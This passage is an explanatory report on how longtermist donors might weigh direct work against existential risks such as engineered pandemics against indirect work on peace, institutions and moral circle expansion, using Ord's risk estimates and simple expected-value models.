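# Existential risk reduction: direct work now, or indirect work on institutions and the moral circle

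## Two questions that are often treated as one

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. Nuclear weapons first made it seem possible for people to cause such an event, and engineered pathogens and advanced AI have since raised the same worry. Many philosophers who work on the subject are longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future are the most important feature of the most important decisions people make. Future generations will probably outnumber the living by thousands or millions to one, as John and MacAskill argued in *Longtermist institutional reform* (2020), so an event that wiped out or ruined their future would be worse than almost anything else.

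A donor can accept all of this and still not know where to send the money. Suppose the donor has three proposals to choose from. One would pay for pandemic defences, such as early detection of new pathogens. Another would fund a campaign for electoral reform, in the hope that better-chosen governments will handle dangerous technologies better. The last would fund advocacy for animals, in the hope that a civilisation that learns to take animals' interests seriously will treat many kinds of beings better for a very long time.

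Ranking the three by how much each would lower existential risk assumes an answer to the question of what to aim at. The aim could be only to lower the chance of catastrophe, or it could also include a better future if no catastrophe comes. How and when to act is a separate question. The donor could act directly and now, through a longer chain of causes, or later, with more money and knowledge.

People who agree about the aim can disagree about the method. Dickens (2020), in *Should We Prioritize Long-Term Existential Risk?*, kept the usual aim but suspected, with about 60% confidence, that most current efforts, including disarmament treaties, lower risk only for a few decades. He proposed building institutions that would keep lowering it in later centuries, though he rated his own thesis "unlikely". MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, changed the aim instead, and some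 of their suggestions are fairly direct, such as a temporary ban on acquiring resources in space or clauses that oblige governments to reauthorise major treaties. On timing, Todd, in *The emerging school of patient longtermism*, described people who expect the crucial moment to come later and see the present mainly as a time to prepare for it.

Common classifications of these views tend to combine aim and method. *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), a podcast conversation at the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, distinguishes four kinds of longtermist. Patient longtermists build capacity for later. Broad longtermists think the next few decades are unusually important but do not know which events will be decisive. The two targeted kinds think they do know, and work either on existential risks or on other lasting changes. When Koehler asked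 whether the broad kind also divides by aim, Todd answered that it could be either, so a donor who joins the broad camp has chosen a method but not an aim.

### What counts as a catastrophe

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) counts extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia as existential catastrophes. A new dark age that eventually ended would not count, however terrible it was. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) describes this definition as essentially equivalent to an older one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which refers to the "permanent and drastic destruction" of potential.

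Greaves finds the word "potential" ambiguous, though. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world, and there is only a 1% chance that anyone ever overthrows it. The best possible future is still possible, so on one reading humanity has lost no potential, yet the concept is meant to cover just this sort of event. Greaves concludes that the concept works only if "potential" means expected value, the value of each possible future weighted by its probability.

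It is less settled how much of that value must be lost for a catastrophe to count as existential. *Against Maxipok*, in which the research group Forethought summarizes a paper it published by MacAskill and Assadi, sets the threshold at a future "roughly as bad as human extinction". In a forum exchange titled *How likely do you think it is*, one participant guessed that most people have in mind a loss of at least 90%, while another thought it odd to exclude a loss of 40%. The threshold affects how losses are classified later in this report, because a lasting change in how good the future is, given that no existential catastrophe occurs, is called a trajectory change.

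Existential security is a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. A steady risk of 1% per century would not qualify, since a catastrophe would occur after a hundred centuries on average. If the risk instead started at 1% per century and fell by a tenth every century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

A risk factor is a condition that raises existential risk without necessarily being a catastrophe itself. A security factor lowers existential risk, often across several causes at once. War between great powers is a common example of a risk factor, and Ord takes it seriously. Many dangers are manageable only if countries cooperate, and Koehler and colleagues point out that war is one of the most likely ways for cooperation to fail. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists (people who try to use evidence and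 reason to do as much good as they can), defines both kinds of factor only by their effect on the probability of catastrophe, not by how good the future would be without one.

### Steps and paths

Direct work is a few causal steps away from lowering the chance of a particular catastrophe, while indirect work is more steps away. The number of steps in a path is separate from the number of paths, and the EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* recommends using "direct" and "indirect" for the number of steps and "narrow" and "broad" for the number of paths. There are interventions that fit each of the four combinations.

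| | Narrow (few paths) | Broad (many paths) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct (few steps) | Stockpiling a vaccine against one feared pathogen | Storing food that would keep survivors alive after a pandemic, a nuclear winter or an asteroid strike |
| Indirect (many steps) | Backing one candidate who might win a seat and then cast the deciding vote on one laboratory-safety bill | Promoting peace between great powers |

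Each extra step makes a plan less likely to succeed. If a plan needs five things to happen and each has a 70% chance, given that the ones before it have happened, the plan succeeds about 17% of the time. One reply to Wiblin's *What is a 'broad intervention' and what is a 'narrow intervention'?* (2015) singled out work that is both indirect and narrow for this reason, because when the work relies on a single long chain, one mistake in the reasoning can eliminate the whole effect. Pursuing several chains improves the odds. With three such five-step chains, the chance that at least one succeeds is 42% if they are independent.

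Having more paths to an outcome doesn't help if the outcome is harmful. Wiblin gives the example of a project that could improve humanity's forecasting ability in many ways, but better forecasting turns out to do harm. He thought that people who favour broad or short chains usually ignore their uncertainty about whether the more remote effects are good or bad.

Counting steps is also difficult. Wiblin's rule of thumb was to count only steps with less than a 99% chance of happening, and he admitted that the result depends on how one groups them. If a chain had ten steps, each with a 99.5% chance of happening, the rule would count none of them, but the chain would still fail about one time in twenty.

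A deeper problem is that nobody can count steps or paths without first specifying the aim. The EA Forum uses bed net distribution as its model of a narrow intervention: somebody hands out a net, somebody hangs it up, and it keeps mosquitoes off. Wiblin had put the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets, on his list of things people typically call *broad*. Both classifications make sense. If the aim is to prevent malaria deaths, the net works through one short causal chain. If the aim is general human empowerment, and through that a better long-run future, it works through many long ones. So the question of method depends on the question of aim, even though an answer to one does not settle the other.

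Regulation of a dangerous technology shows how blurred the categories get. One example is a campaign for a law that requires laboratories to obtain a licence before they work with certain pathogens. An inspector who one day shuts a careless laboratory is doing very direct work. The donor who pays for the campaign is further back, because legislators have to pass the bill, an agency has to enforce it, and laboratories have to comply. The number of paths also changes along the way. Wiblin noticed that lobbying often has a bottleneck at the change in the law, and that many paths open up after it. A licensing law might prevent an accident or block a terrorist's order. It might also leave the state with an inspectorate that can take on the next technology, and by then it looks more like a better institution than a pandemic defence. Counting from the donation, the campaign is moderately indirect,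 and a more exact answer would probably add little.

### What an action is worth

Steps and paths describe how an action works, and leave open how much good it does. For that, MacAskill and Assadi offer a simple piece of algebra. They compare each action with a baseline in which the donor just wastes the money, and they measure value from a world where catastrophe is certain, so that catastrophe counts as zero. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and let K be the expected value of the future given that none occurs. The future is then worth P × K, and the gain from an action is:

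**gain = (change in P) × (old K) + (new P) × (change in K)**

They call the part before the plus sign the action's existential impact, and the part after it the trajectory impact.

As an invented example, suppose P is 80% and K is 100, so the expected value of the future is 80. Electoral reform raises P to 81% because governments manage emergencies slightly better, and raises K to 102 because they also govern slightly better from then on. The existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the trajectory impact is 0.81 × 2 = 1.62. The total is 2.62, so a donor who looked only at the chance of catastrophe would miss more than half of the impact.

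With these starting values, raising P by one percentage point is worth as much as raising K by 1.25%. The algebra gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is that people acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. This works well only if K is hard to change compared with P.

The formula sets the value of a catastrophe at zero, which assumes that an action cannot make catastrophes better or worse. A permanent dystopia full of suffering could be much worse than extinction, and a donor who worries about that needs to add a term for how much an action changes the value of the future if a catastrophe happens.

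The split also depends on how much loss counts as an existential catastrophe. In a comment on the forum version of *Against Maxipok*, one reader suggested that most harmful lock-ins (states that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave once it enters them) would destroy more than nine-tenths of the future's value, and so would count as existential catastrophes. Preventing them would then raise P and leave K unchanged. MacAskill has also used a different split. In a comment on *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, he objected that "existential risk" blurs two ways of affecting the future, and he divided the future's value into its duration and its average value over time. A permanent world dictatorship lowers P in the formula above, but in this second split it lowers average value and may not affect duration. Classifying an effect differently doesn't change how much good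 the donor does, but it can easily change what the donor thinks to look for.

Institutions can affect both P and K. Koehler and colleagues mention institutions that are better at providing global public goods, which would probably lower many existential risks together and so affect P. MacAskill and Assadi focus more on K. They list the design of the first global government and whether today's most powerful countries stay democratic among the things that could shape the future indefinitely.

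The effects can also oppose each other. In one of their thought experiments, small terrorist groups with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce the value of civilisation at all later times by 5%. If K is 100 and there is no other risk, removing the risk adds 1 and the lock-in subtracts 5, so the world government is a bad idea even though it is a security factor.

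Moral circle expansion means widening the set of beings whose interests people and institutions take into account. Whether it mainly affects P or K seems to depend on which beings are included. A public that gave real weight to future generations would presumably spend more on making sure they exist, which raises P. Laws and institutions that protect future generations, the subject of John and MacAskill's paper, are both institutional reform and moral circle expansion. Concern for animals, or for digital minds if some of them turn out to have experiences that matter, bears more on K, because it affects how a surviving civilisation treats beings who might greatly outnumber humans. It could also raise P if people who care about animals become more careful with human lives, but that effect is less direct and more doubtful.

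*Crucial questions for longtermists*, a list of open problems from the research group Convergence Analysis, puts moral circles under ways of improving the future other than avoiding catastrophe, and institutions under risk factors and security factors. Each topic also belongs under the other heading, though the division is sensible for a reading list. Calling either one a security factor describes its effect on P but leaves out its effect on K. Animal advocacy might deserve the donor's money even if it is a very weak security factor. Electoral reform needs estimates of its effects on both P and K, while an estimate of the effect on P may be enough for pandemic defences.

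Longtermists disagree about what to prioritize. Some would fund direct work on the largest risks of the coming decades. Others would reduce the same risks indirectly, by promoting peace and better institutions, or save the money for a more decisive moment. MacAskill and Assadi want work on K alongside work on P, and advocates of moral circle expansion would start by widening the range of beings whose interests count.

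## The case for working directly on the largest risks now

People who would fund pandemic defences ahead of electoral reform or animal advocacy usually start from the size of a few risks. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. *The case for reducing existential risks*, by 80,000 Hours, reproduces his estimates for each risk. He puts unaligned AI (AI that people fail to keep under control) at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each, and all natural risks together at 1 in 10,000. Ord explained the AI figure in *#72*, an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020). He sees a roughly 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a one-in-five chance that they then lose control of the future. These are rough guesses, but even if they are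 several times too high, the largest risks remain far above the natural ones.

### The standard argument

Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, reconstruct the usual argument for longtermism from risks like these. In outline it has five steps:

1. Existential risk from technology is worryingly high.
2. Society could do things that would lower it significantly, such as preparing for pandemics, regulating dangerous technologies and avoiding war between great powers.
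3. The whole future of humanity is at stake, so even a tiny reduction in risk has enormous expected value.
4. Nearly all of that value lies more than a century away.
5. The expected benefits of lowering these risks are therefore vastly greater than anything people could achieve for the next hundred years alone. If some other action is better still, most of its benefits must also lie in the far future.

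A typical low estimate of the expected number of future lives is 10^16. Even if ten billion of these fall in the next hundred years, they are only a millionth of the total. Greaves and Tarsney put the number for that period at about 100 million, which must be too low, since more than eight billion people are already alive. With 10^16 lives at stake, lowering existential risk by one in a billion saves ten million lives in expectation. Bed nets from the Against Malaria Foundation saved a life for about $7,500 in 2017, so saving ten million lives that way would cost $75 billion.

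Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, argues that the case for direct work doesn't need to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous benefit, a kind of calculation many people distrust. The average biosecurity project that longtermists fund is meant to prevent pandemics in the next 10 to 30 years, and such a pandemic could kill the donor and everyone the donor knows. 80,000 Hours guesses that $100 billion could lower extinction risk by one percentage point over the century. With ten billion people alive, that would save 100 million lives in expectation at $1,000 each, which is cheaper than bed nets. But a more detailed estimate by Greg Lewis came to about $300,000 per life, partly because he assumed a total extinction risk of only 1%. On his figures, bed nets save far more lives per dollar if only people alive today count. The benefit to the present generation still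 gives donors with doubts about the far future a reason to fund direct work, though it may not be enough on its own.

MacAskill, replying to Alexander, also did not want to rely on the two outlooks agreeing. He thought any agreement was "very fragile", because it could end as more money goes into risk reduction or the evidence changes.

### Minimal and expansive longtermism

Greaves and Tarsney show that the standard argument supports only a limited claim, which they call minimal longtermism. Minimal longtermism holds that, for reasons concerning the far future, it is extremely important for philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers to direct significantly more resources to technological existential risks. The argument supports only this one kind of action, in a few kinds of decision, at today's level of spending. Moving less than 2% of world output might be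 enough to use up the opportunities for such work.

Expansive longtermism goes further on three dimensions. The first claim is that there are very many ways to greatly improve the far future, and that they have little else in common. The second is that effects on the far future determine which option is best in nearly all decisions that nearly everyone faces. The third is that this would probably remain true for decades even if more than half of world output went to projects chosen for those effects. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another.

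The claim about decisions is the hardest to believe. A transport minister planning a bus network can't give the budget to AI safety researchers, and someone choosing breakfast has no option that directly reduces existential risk. Defenders of the expansive view reply that small choices still affect large social variables. A more expensive breakfast leaves less money to save, which very slightly slows economic growth, and growth probably affects the long-run future, for better or worse. Whether such effects outweigh the taste of the breakfast depends on whether the long-run stakes are astronomically larger than the near-term ones or only a hundred times larger, which Greaves and Tarsney leave open.

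The donor with three proposals has more reason to care how many ways there are to improve the future. If lowering technological risk is the only one that works, "longtermism" is a misleading label, because it makes projects that may be hopeless seem as credible as pandemic defences. The standard argument can't settle whether it is the only one, because it compares direct work with bed nets and never with electoral reform. One of its examples, avoiding war between great powers, is also indirect. Putting direct work first therefore requires further reasons.

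### A chain short enough to check

Better disease surveillance helps people notice a new pathogen sooner, when it is easier to contain. A funder can check much of this before an outbreak, for example by sending a laboratory an unfamiliar sample and timing the result, or by running an exercise to see whether the health ministry acts on a warning.

Education might also lower existential risk. Greaves and Tarsney suggest that better schools would improve the supply of scientists and officials and produce better-informed voters, who might demand better policies on pandemics and nuclear weapons. But someone who funds a school has no comparable way to find out whether any of this happened. 80,000 Hours thinks the effects are so diffuse that education would have to improve on a very large scale before anyone noticed a change in risk.

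The best reply is that nobody can check the most important step in either direct or indirect work. A funder can verify that a surveillance system detects pathogens, but nobody can observe whether it prevented an extinction. 80,000 Hours accepts that existential risks look less solvable than global health problems, where funders have decades of evidence about what works. Direct work requires fewer guesses than indirect work, but it still requires a large one about whether it prevents extinction.

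Direct work also requires a known danger. In 1900, people listing the greatest risks to civilisation would probably have left out nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and AI. Ord puts the risk from unforeseen human-caused threats at about 1 in 30, roughly a fifth of his total, and no targeted project can be designed for those. His answer to the historical argument for broad work is that most of today's risk comes from technologies developed since the middle of the twentieth century, so people now have targets that earlier generations lacked. That is a good reason to work directly on the four-fifths of the risk that has been identified. For the rest, 80,000 Hours recommends broad efforts while the details are uncertain and a gradual shift towards targeted ones as a risk gets closer.

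### Efforts that could do good or harm

When an intervention works through a long chain of causes, it can be hard to tell even whether its effect is good. Davidmanheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, raises this objection to attempts to improve the future beyond ensuring survival. The most plausible causes of extinction are well known, and people have at least some ways to reduce them, if only by not causing them. The futures in which humanity survives are open-ended and poorly understood. Most interventions would plausibly help in many of those futures and do harm in many others, and nobody is likely to know the relative probabilities. For example, an electoral reform that makes governments more responsive could lead to stricter laboratory rules in one future, but in another it could let frightened voters push their government into an arms race.

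A simple model shows how strong the uncertainty has to be. Suppose an effort does an amount of good *v* with probability *p*, and otherwise does an equal amount of harm. Its expected value is (2*p* − 1) × *v*. If *p* is 50%, the effort is worth nothing. If *p* is 55%, it keeps a tenth of its value, and if *p* is 75% it keeps half. So the fact that an effort could backfire only discounts it, and the discount is total only when the chances are even. Greaves and Tarsney mention a more cautious way to handle weak evidence, which seems better to me than assuming even chances—

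to start from the assumption that any one choice barely changes humanity's long-run prospects, and to move only slightly from it when the evidence is ambiguous.

Economic growth is the clearest case of an effort that could either raise or lower existential risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that faster growth would lower total risk by shortening the period in which technology is dangerous. But if the risk from AI depends on the values of whoever builds the first very capable systems, and those values are improving over time, faster growth would mean the systems are built sooner, by people with worse values. Greaves and Tarsney consider the overall direction unclear. When asked about it in 2020, Ord didn't know either, and he thought it was in some ways the wrong question. He called the effect of growth second-order, meaning that in either direction it is small compared with what the same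 people could do by working on existential risk directly. He gave no estimate, so the comparison rests on his judgement, though he has thought about such comparisons for a long time.

Growth is an unusually unclear case, though. Greaves and Tarsney think the direction of the effect is clearer for better education, better collective foresight and better decisions by powerful institutions, even if its size is unknown. Ord's remark also doesn't apply to every indirect effect, since he regards war between great powers as a serious risk factor.

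Direct work can backfire too. A treaty against biological weapons inspired Japan's programme to develop them in the Second World War, on the reasoning that anything Western powers wanted to outlaw must be especially good to have. Some scientists make pathogens more infectious in the laboratory to learn which mutations to watch for, and Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that this research poses risks too. Such problems are easier to spot in advance when there are few steps between the work and its intended effect, but they can still occur.

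Tyler John raised a different difficulty in the comments on Davidmanheim's post. Anyone who values survival for the sake of the far future must have some view of what the survivors will do, and people may be able to influence some of the things that view depends on. Davidmanheim answered that people can want to prevent extinction without being longtermists. That is true, but it doesn't help a donor whose main reason for preventing extinction is the far future. If nobody can say anything about which futures are good, it is also doubtful that reaching them is valuable.

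### Extinction needs no upkeep

Most effects become harder to predict the further ahead one looks. Greaves and Tarsney treat extinction as an exception because it has its own lock-in mechanism. If a pandemic kills everyone in 2060, there will still be no people in the year 10,000, and nobody has to do anything to keep it that way. They see no clear comparable mechanism for improvements in culture or institutions, which later generations can reverse and whose effects may fade.

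A comparison with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a reform makes each century 1% better while it lasts, but has a 10% chance of being undone each century. It lasts ten centuries on average, so it is worth a tenth of a century. Now suppose a pandemic defence lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and humanity would last 10,000 more centuries on average if it avoided that extinction. The defence is worth ten centuries, a hundred times as much as the reform.

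The permanence of extinction strongly favours direct work only if later risk is low, because humanity could survive this century and still go extinct later. If the risk stays at 1% per century, humanity lasts about a hundred more centuries on average. The same pandemic defence then adds only a tenth of a century to that average, about as much as the reform.

Institutions might also become more durable. Derek Shiller, another commenter on Davidmanheim's post, expects technology, especially AI, to make people better at designing institutions that perpetuate themselves. John described an extreme version in which people build powerful AI agents with well-understood, stable goals, and these agents, having no rivals, determine what happens from then on. Davidmanheim replied that giving such agents the right goals is AI alignment, which most people would count as closer to preventing existential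 catastrophe. That classification is fair, but two well-controlled systems could still have different goals and produce very different futures, so somebody would have to work on which goals to choose.

### The funding ratio and the next dollar

Ord's argument from neglect is meant to persuade even people who value broad work. According to the EA Forum, he argues that broad interventions receive tens of thousands of times more funding than narrow ones, so people who reasonably disagree about their merits should still favour narrow ones for now.

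The ratio of broad to narrow spending depends heavily on what each total includes. 80,000 Hours gives rough annual figures from around 2017. Education in the United States alone received about $1.8 trillion from public and private sources, while AI safety research received $10 million, a ratio of 180,000 to 1. Adding $1 billion for preventing extreme pandemics and $1–10 billion for nuclear security to the narrow total lowers the ratio to roughly 160–900 to 1. Also adding the $300 billion or more spent on climate change lowers it to less than 6 to 1.

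Counting broad work worldwide would raise all of these ratios. For illustration, Greaves and Tarsney assume that the world spends about $1 billion a year on existential risk, or 0.001% of its output. Broad spending would have to be $20 trillion, a fifth of world output, to be 20,000 times larger. That is believable if "broad" includes most schooling, health care and government, and if "narrow" leaves out nearly all climate and nuclear spending.

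What the next dollar would do depends on how quickly returns diminish, not just on total spending. A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of spending brings the same benefit, and the value of one more dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. If broad spending is 20,000 times narrow spending, the next broad dollar would then lower risk more than the next narrow one only if doubling all broad spending lowered risk more than 20,000 times as much as doubling all narrow spending. Doubling broad spending can't remove more than the whole risk, which Ord puts at about 17 percentage points. So doubling narrow spending would need to achieve only a small reduction in risk, more than about 0.0008 percentage points, for the next narrow dollar to do more good.

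This is a strong argument about the average dollar spent on broad work, but donors don't have to fund the average project. Most education money pays for teaching children to read, and nobody allocates it with existential risk in mind. Long-range forecasting is also broad work, and Greaves and Tarsney call it quite neglected. Well-funded fields can also have neglected areas. In Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers*, Ord complained that only a fraction of the huge amount of climate change work looks at the worst outcomes. He also told Wiblin and colleagues that some opportunities can be a hundred times better than others. An advantage of that size would still leave a 20,000-fold ratio at 200, but it would reduce a ratio between 160 and 900 to between 1.6 and 9.

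Some narrow work is neglected because it is hard to fund. In 2020 the Biological Weapons Convention had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. Wiblin asked why a billionaire didn't just fund it. Ord, who said he was no expert on this, thought the original agreement might fix the number of permanent staff, and that a large gift from one country could look like an attempt to get its way. Expanding the convention would probably take broad international support, the kind of cooperation indirect work tries to build.

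Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the idea of risk and security factors was "a dangerous observation", because it could lead people who care about existential risk into generic work that everyone already regards as important. Even a very large risk factor can be a poor choice to work on if almost everything affects it and one more person makes little difference. Koehler added that the idea could tempt people to justify whatever they had wanted to work on anyway.

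The advantage of direct work shrinks as spending on it grows, however large that advantage is now. 80,000 Hours might switch to a different issue if spending on these risks rose a hundredfold. Greaves and Tarsney calculate how much should go to risk reduction if the only alternative is present consumption and both have logarithmic returns. They start from the 0.001% of world output mentioned above. If another dollar for risk reduction is currently worth ten times as much as a dollar for someone living on $500 a year, the two become equally valuable once risk spending has grown tenfold, to 0.01% of output. An income of $500 for everyone would take about 4% of output, so the best split gives consumption 400 times as much as risk reduction, which gets just under 0.25%. If the dollar for risk reduction is worth 10,000 times as much, its share rises to 71%. The share stays under the 2% associated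 with minimal longtermism as long as the starting advantage is below about 80 to one.

Greaves and Tarsney also describe two ways the world might look if it devoted very large resources to the far future. In the first, most people work in asteroid defence, AI safety laboratories or counterterrorism, and a small farming sector supplies them with rice and beans. In the second, returns to focused work diminish quickly, and after a modest investment the best remaining ways to lower risk are effective government, a working economy and an educated, contented public. They find the first somewhat less plausible.

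## The case for lowering risk indirectly through security factors

If effective government and an educated public lower existential risk, they probably lower the risk from engineered pandemics, AI and dangers nobody has identified yet. Ord's estimates list each cause of catastrophe separately, so conditions like these have no obvious place in them. In global health, his earlier field, he found a way to compare such conditions with particular risks.

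### A method from public health

Researchers who study the global burden of disease total ill health by cause, such as cancer or heart attacks. Smoking contributes to several of these totals, so to measure its effect they estimate how far ill health as a whole would fall if nobody smoked. Ord does the same with existential risk. He takes the total for the coming century, estimates what it would be without one particular condition, and attributes the difference to that condition. The equivalent measure for a security factor is how far risk would fall if there were more of it.

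Ord's main example is war between great powers. He told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, that a guarantee of no such war this century would remove about a tenth of the total risk, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. A tenth of his 1 in 6 total is about 1.7 percentage points, which is half of what he attributes to engineered pandemics and more than 150 times what he attributes to all natural risks together. Ord had noticed that effective altruists tended to regard someone working on asteroids as one of their own, but not someone easing tensions between China and America, even though the second person is working on a much larger part of the problem on his figures.

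By Ord's estimates, nuclear weapons account for only 0.1 of the 1.7 points. He sees a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century and a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential, which makes 1 in 1,000 overall. Nearly all the rest has to come from war, or the expectation of war, making people handle AI, pathogens and unforeseen technologies more dangerously. Greaves and Tarsney describe peace mainly as a way to lower nuclear risk. Anyone who thinks lowering nuclear risk is the only important effect of peace should put war's contribution much closer to 0.1 points than to 1.7.

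Ord thinks climate change is a smaller factor, worth between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He is sceptical of stories in which one disaster makes another worse, because both have to happen. Suppose extreme warming has a 1 in 20 chance of happening and would make a natural pandemic ten times as likely to cause extinction. Ord puts extinction from a natural pandemic at about 1 in 10,000, so the warming adds less than 0.005 points. Moderate warming could matter far more if it strained governments and diplomacy. If that strain raised the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by a tenth, it would account for about 1.2 points. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk think climate change is much more dangerous than Ord does, largely because of its indirect effects.

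Ord has since revised his view of several risks, though he has given no new total and no new figure for war. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear weapons had risen, with no clear direction for pandemics or AI. In his book, he had called it "almost unthinkable" that great powers would fight each other this decade. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then brought nuclear powers closer to war. New START, the main nuclear treaty between Russia and the United States, was due to expire in February 2026 and could not be renewed again, and he thought arsenals would most likely grow.

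His reasons for optimism about the climate apply mostly to direct risk. Emissions are well below the worst path that scientists had considered, and the likely range for warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide has narrowed from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Both changes make extreme warming less likely. They do much less to reduce the strain that moderate warming puts on diplomacy, so climate change may still be nearly as important a risk factor as before, even if the direct risk has fallen.

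### One percentage point less war

Nobody can guarantee peace for a century. A donor who pays for diplomacy might at best make war slightly less likely, and a toy model helps to show what that would be worth. Its inputs are invented to match Ord's total. Suppose the chance of a great-power war this century is one in three, and existential risk is 20% if the war happens and 15% if it doesn't. Total risk is then:

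**(1/3 × 20%) + (2/3 × 15%) = 16.7%**

Abolishing war would lower the total by 1.7 points, or a tenth, to 15%. Lowering the chance of war by one percentage point would lower the total by a hundredth of the five-point gap, or 0.05 points. To achieve the same reduction, a pandemic project would have to remove about 1.5% of the risk that Ord attributes to engineered pandemics.

Abolishing war would reduce existential risk more if war were more likely, but the benefit of cutting the chance of war by one percentage point depends only on the gap between the risk with war and the risk without it. If the chance of war rose to one in two, total risk would be 17.5% and abolishing war would remove 2.5 points. A one-point cut in the chance of war would still remove 0.05 points.

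Ord's estimate of a tenth is therefore not enough to say what a small reduction in the chance of war is worth. War could be unlikely and extremely dangerous, or likely and only somewhat dangerous:

| Chance of war | Risk if war happens | Risk if it doesn't | Total risk | Fall in risk from one point less war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 31.7% | 15% | 16.7% | 0.17 points |
| 33% | 20% | 15% | 16.7% | 0.05 points |
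| 50% | 18.3% | 15% | 16.7% | 0.03 points |

Abolishing war removes a tenth of the risk in every row, but cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth five times as much in the top row as in the bottom one.

Fear of war complicates this further. In his book, Ord asks how much risk would disappear if people *knew* that the great powers would not fight. They would also stop preparing for war, and those preparations may cause much of the danger. Suppose risk is 15% with neither war nor the fear of it, 16% with fear but no war, and 18% with war. If the chance of war is one in three, total risk is again 16.7%, and a trusted guarantee of peace again removes a tenth of it. But cutting the chance of war by one percentage point, while leaving everyone as frightened as before, now lowers risk by only 0.02 points. A treaty that calms both sides might do more good than a secret change that makes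 war less likely.

It also matters whether war *causes* the gap. Reckless leaders might both start wars and tolerate careless laboratories. In that case, preventing a war would not make the laboratories more careful.

### Why the shares can exceed the whole

Someone who estimated the contribution of every factor in this way could easily account for more than 100% of existential risk. For example, a certain catastrophe might happen only if a country at war released an engineered pathogen and other countries missed the first cases. If its probability is 2%, abolishing war would remove two percentage points of risk, and so would perfect disease surveillance. The separate estimates add up to four points, but doing both would remove only two. As Ord told Wiblin and colleagues, once somebody has eliminated one factor, eliminating another "won't do what it says on the tin".

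Factors also overlap with the risks themselves. Ord's figures for AI, pandemics and other risks already include the 1.7 percentage points he attributes to war, so adding those points to his total of 1 in 6 would count them twice.

The individual estimates can still be right, because each one is about what would happen if a single factor changed and everything else stayed the same. But a donor also needs to know what other people are already doing. If surveillance already caught nine in ten of these outbreaks, abolishing war would remove only 0.2 points through this route. Other factors are worth more together. A forecasting institute, for example, is more useful to a government that listens to it.

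### Five indirect routes

Greaves and Tarsney discuss education, foresight, moral values, institutional decision-making and peace as indirect ways to lower technological risk.

Education, which is meant to produce better officials and better-informed voters, is slow. A child who starts school in 2026 will probably be in her thirties before she runs a laboratory or advises a minister, so schooling can do little about a danger that peaks in the next twenty years. Training people who already hold those jobs would be faster but would reach far fewer people.

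Foresight could help within a few years. Greaves and Tarsney suggest training more professional forecasters, building better systems to direct their work, and using the results. With AI, it would help to know when very capable systems will arrive, who will build them, what approach they will use, and how quickly the systems will improve afterwards. But a forecast lowers risk only if somebody acts on it, and not every reaction is helpful. For example, a government that learns its rival is two years from a breakthrough might fund safety research, or it might race to get there first.

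Better values would make people more willing to act against existential risks, and better decision-making would help powerful institutions act effectively. Greaves and Tarsney say only that such improvements would "presumably" reduce risk. Good values and good decision-making seem to depend on each other. A government that cares about future generations still needs a working health ministry to stop a pandemic, and a very competent government with bad aims may build more dangerous weapons.

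Proponents describe three ways to promote peace. The first is to contain conflicts between smaller countries before they draw in the great powers. The second is to protect democracy in the great powers, since democracies are less likely to fight each other. The third is cultural exchange, which could make people in different countries more averse to war with each other. Containing a regional conflict has the fewest steps between the work and a lower existential risk, and an outsider can at least see whether the fighting stopped.

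In the toy model, work on peace changes the chance of war, while work on the other four mostly lowers risk whether or not war occurs. A general improvement that cut both the 20% and the 15% by a hundredth of their size would lower total risk by 0.17 points, more than three times the effect of a one-point cut in the chance of war. Small improvements are valuable when they apply to every risk, but they are hard to achieve because a hundredth of all existential risk is a lot for any one project to remove.

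All five goals greatly benefit people alive now, so governments and philanthropists already spend heavily on many of them. Greaves and Tarsney think further progress on some may be so difficult that extra effort does less good than the best near-term charities, even counting the effect on existential risk. They make exceptions for long-range forecasting and for health systems in poorer countries, many of which are badly underfunded. Nuclear peace work may be another exception, because the MacArthur Foundation, which used to provide about 45% of its funding, has left the field. Ord reported that experts were having to find other careers.

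The best evidence that indirect work matters may come from Covid. Experts expected a vaccine to take at least a couple of years, and several were ready within one year, but the political response was worse than expected. Ord had written that humanity would put its quarrels aside when faced with a clear and present danger. It did for a few months, but then the response split along existing national and political lines. Spending on defences against future pandemics was also disappointing, especially in the United States. If a worse pandemic went the same way, countries would lack cooperation as much as technology, and direct work on vaccines would not make them cooperate.

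### AI systems already in use

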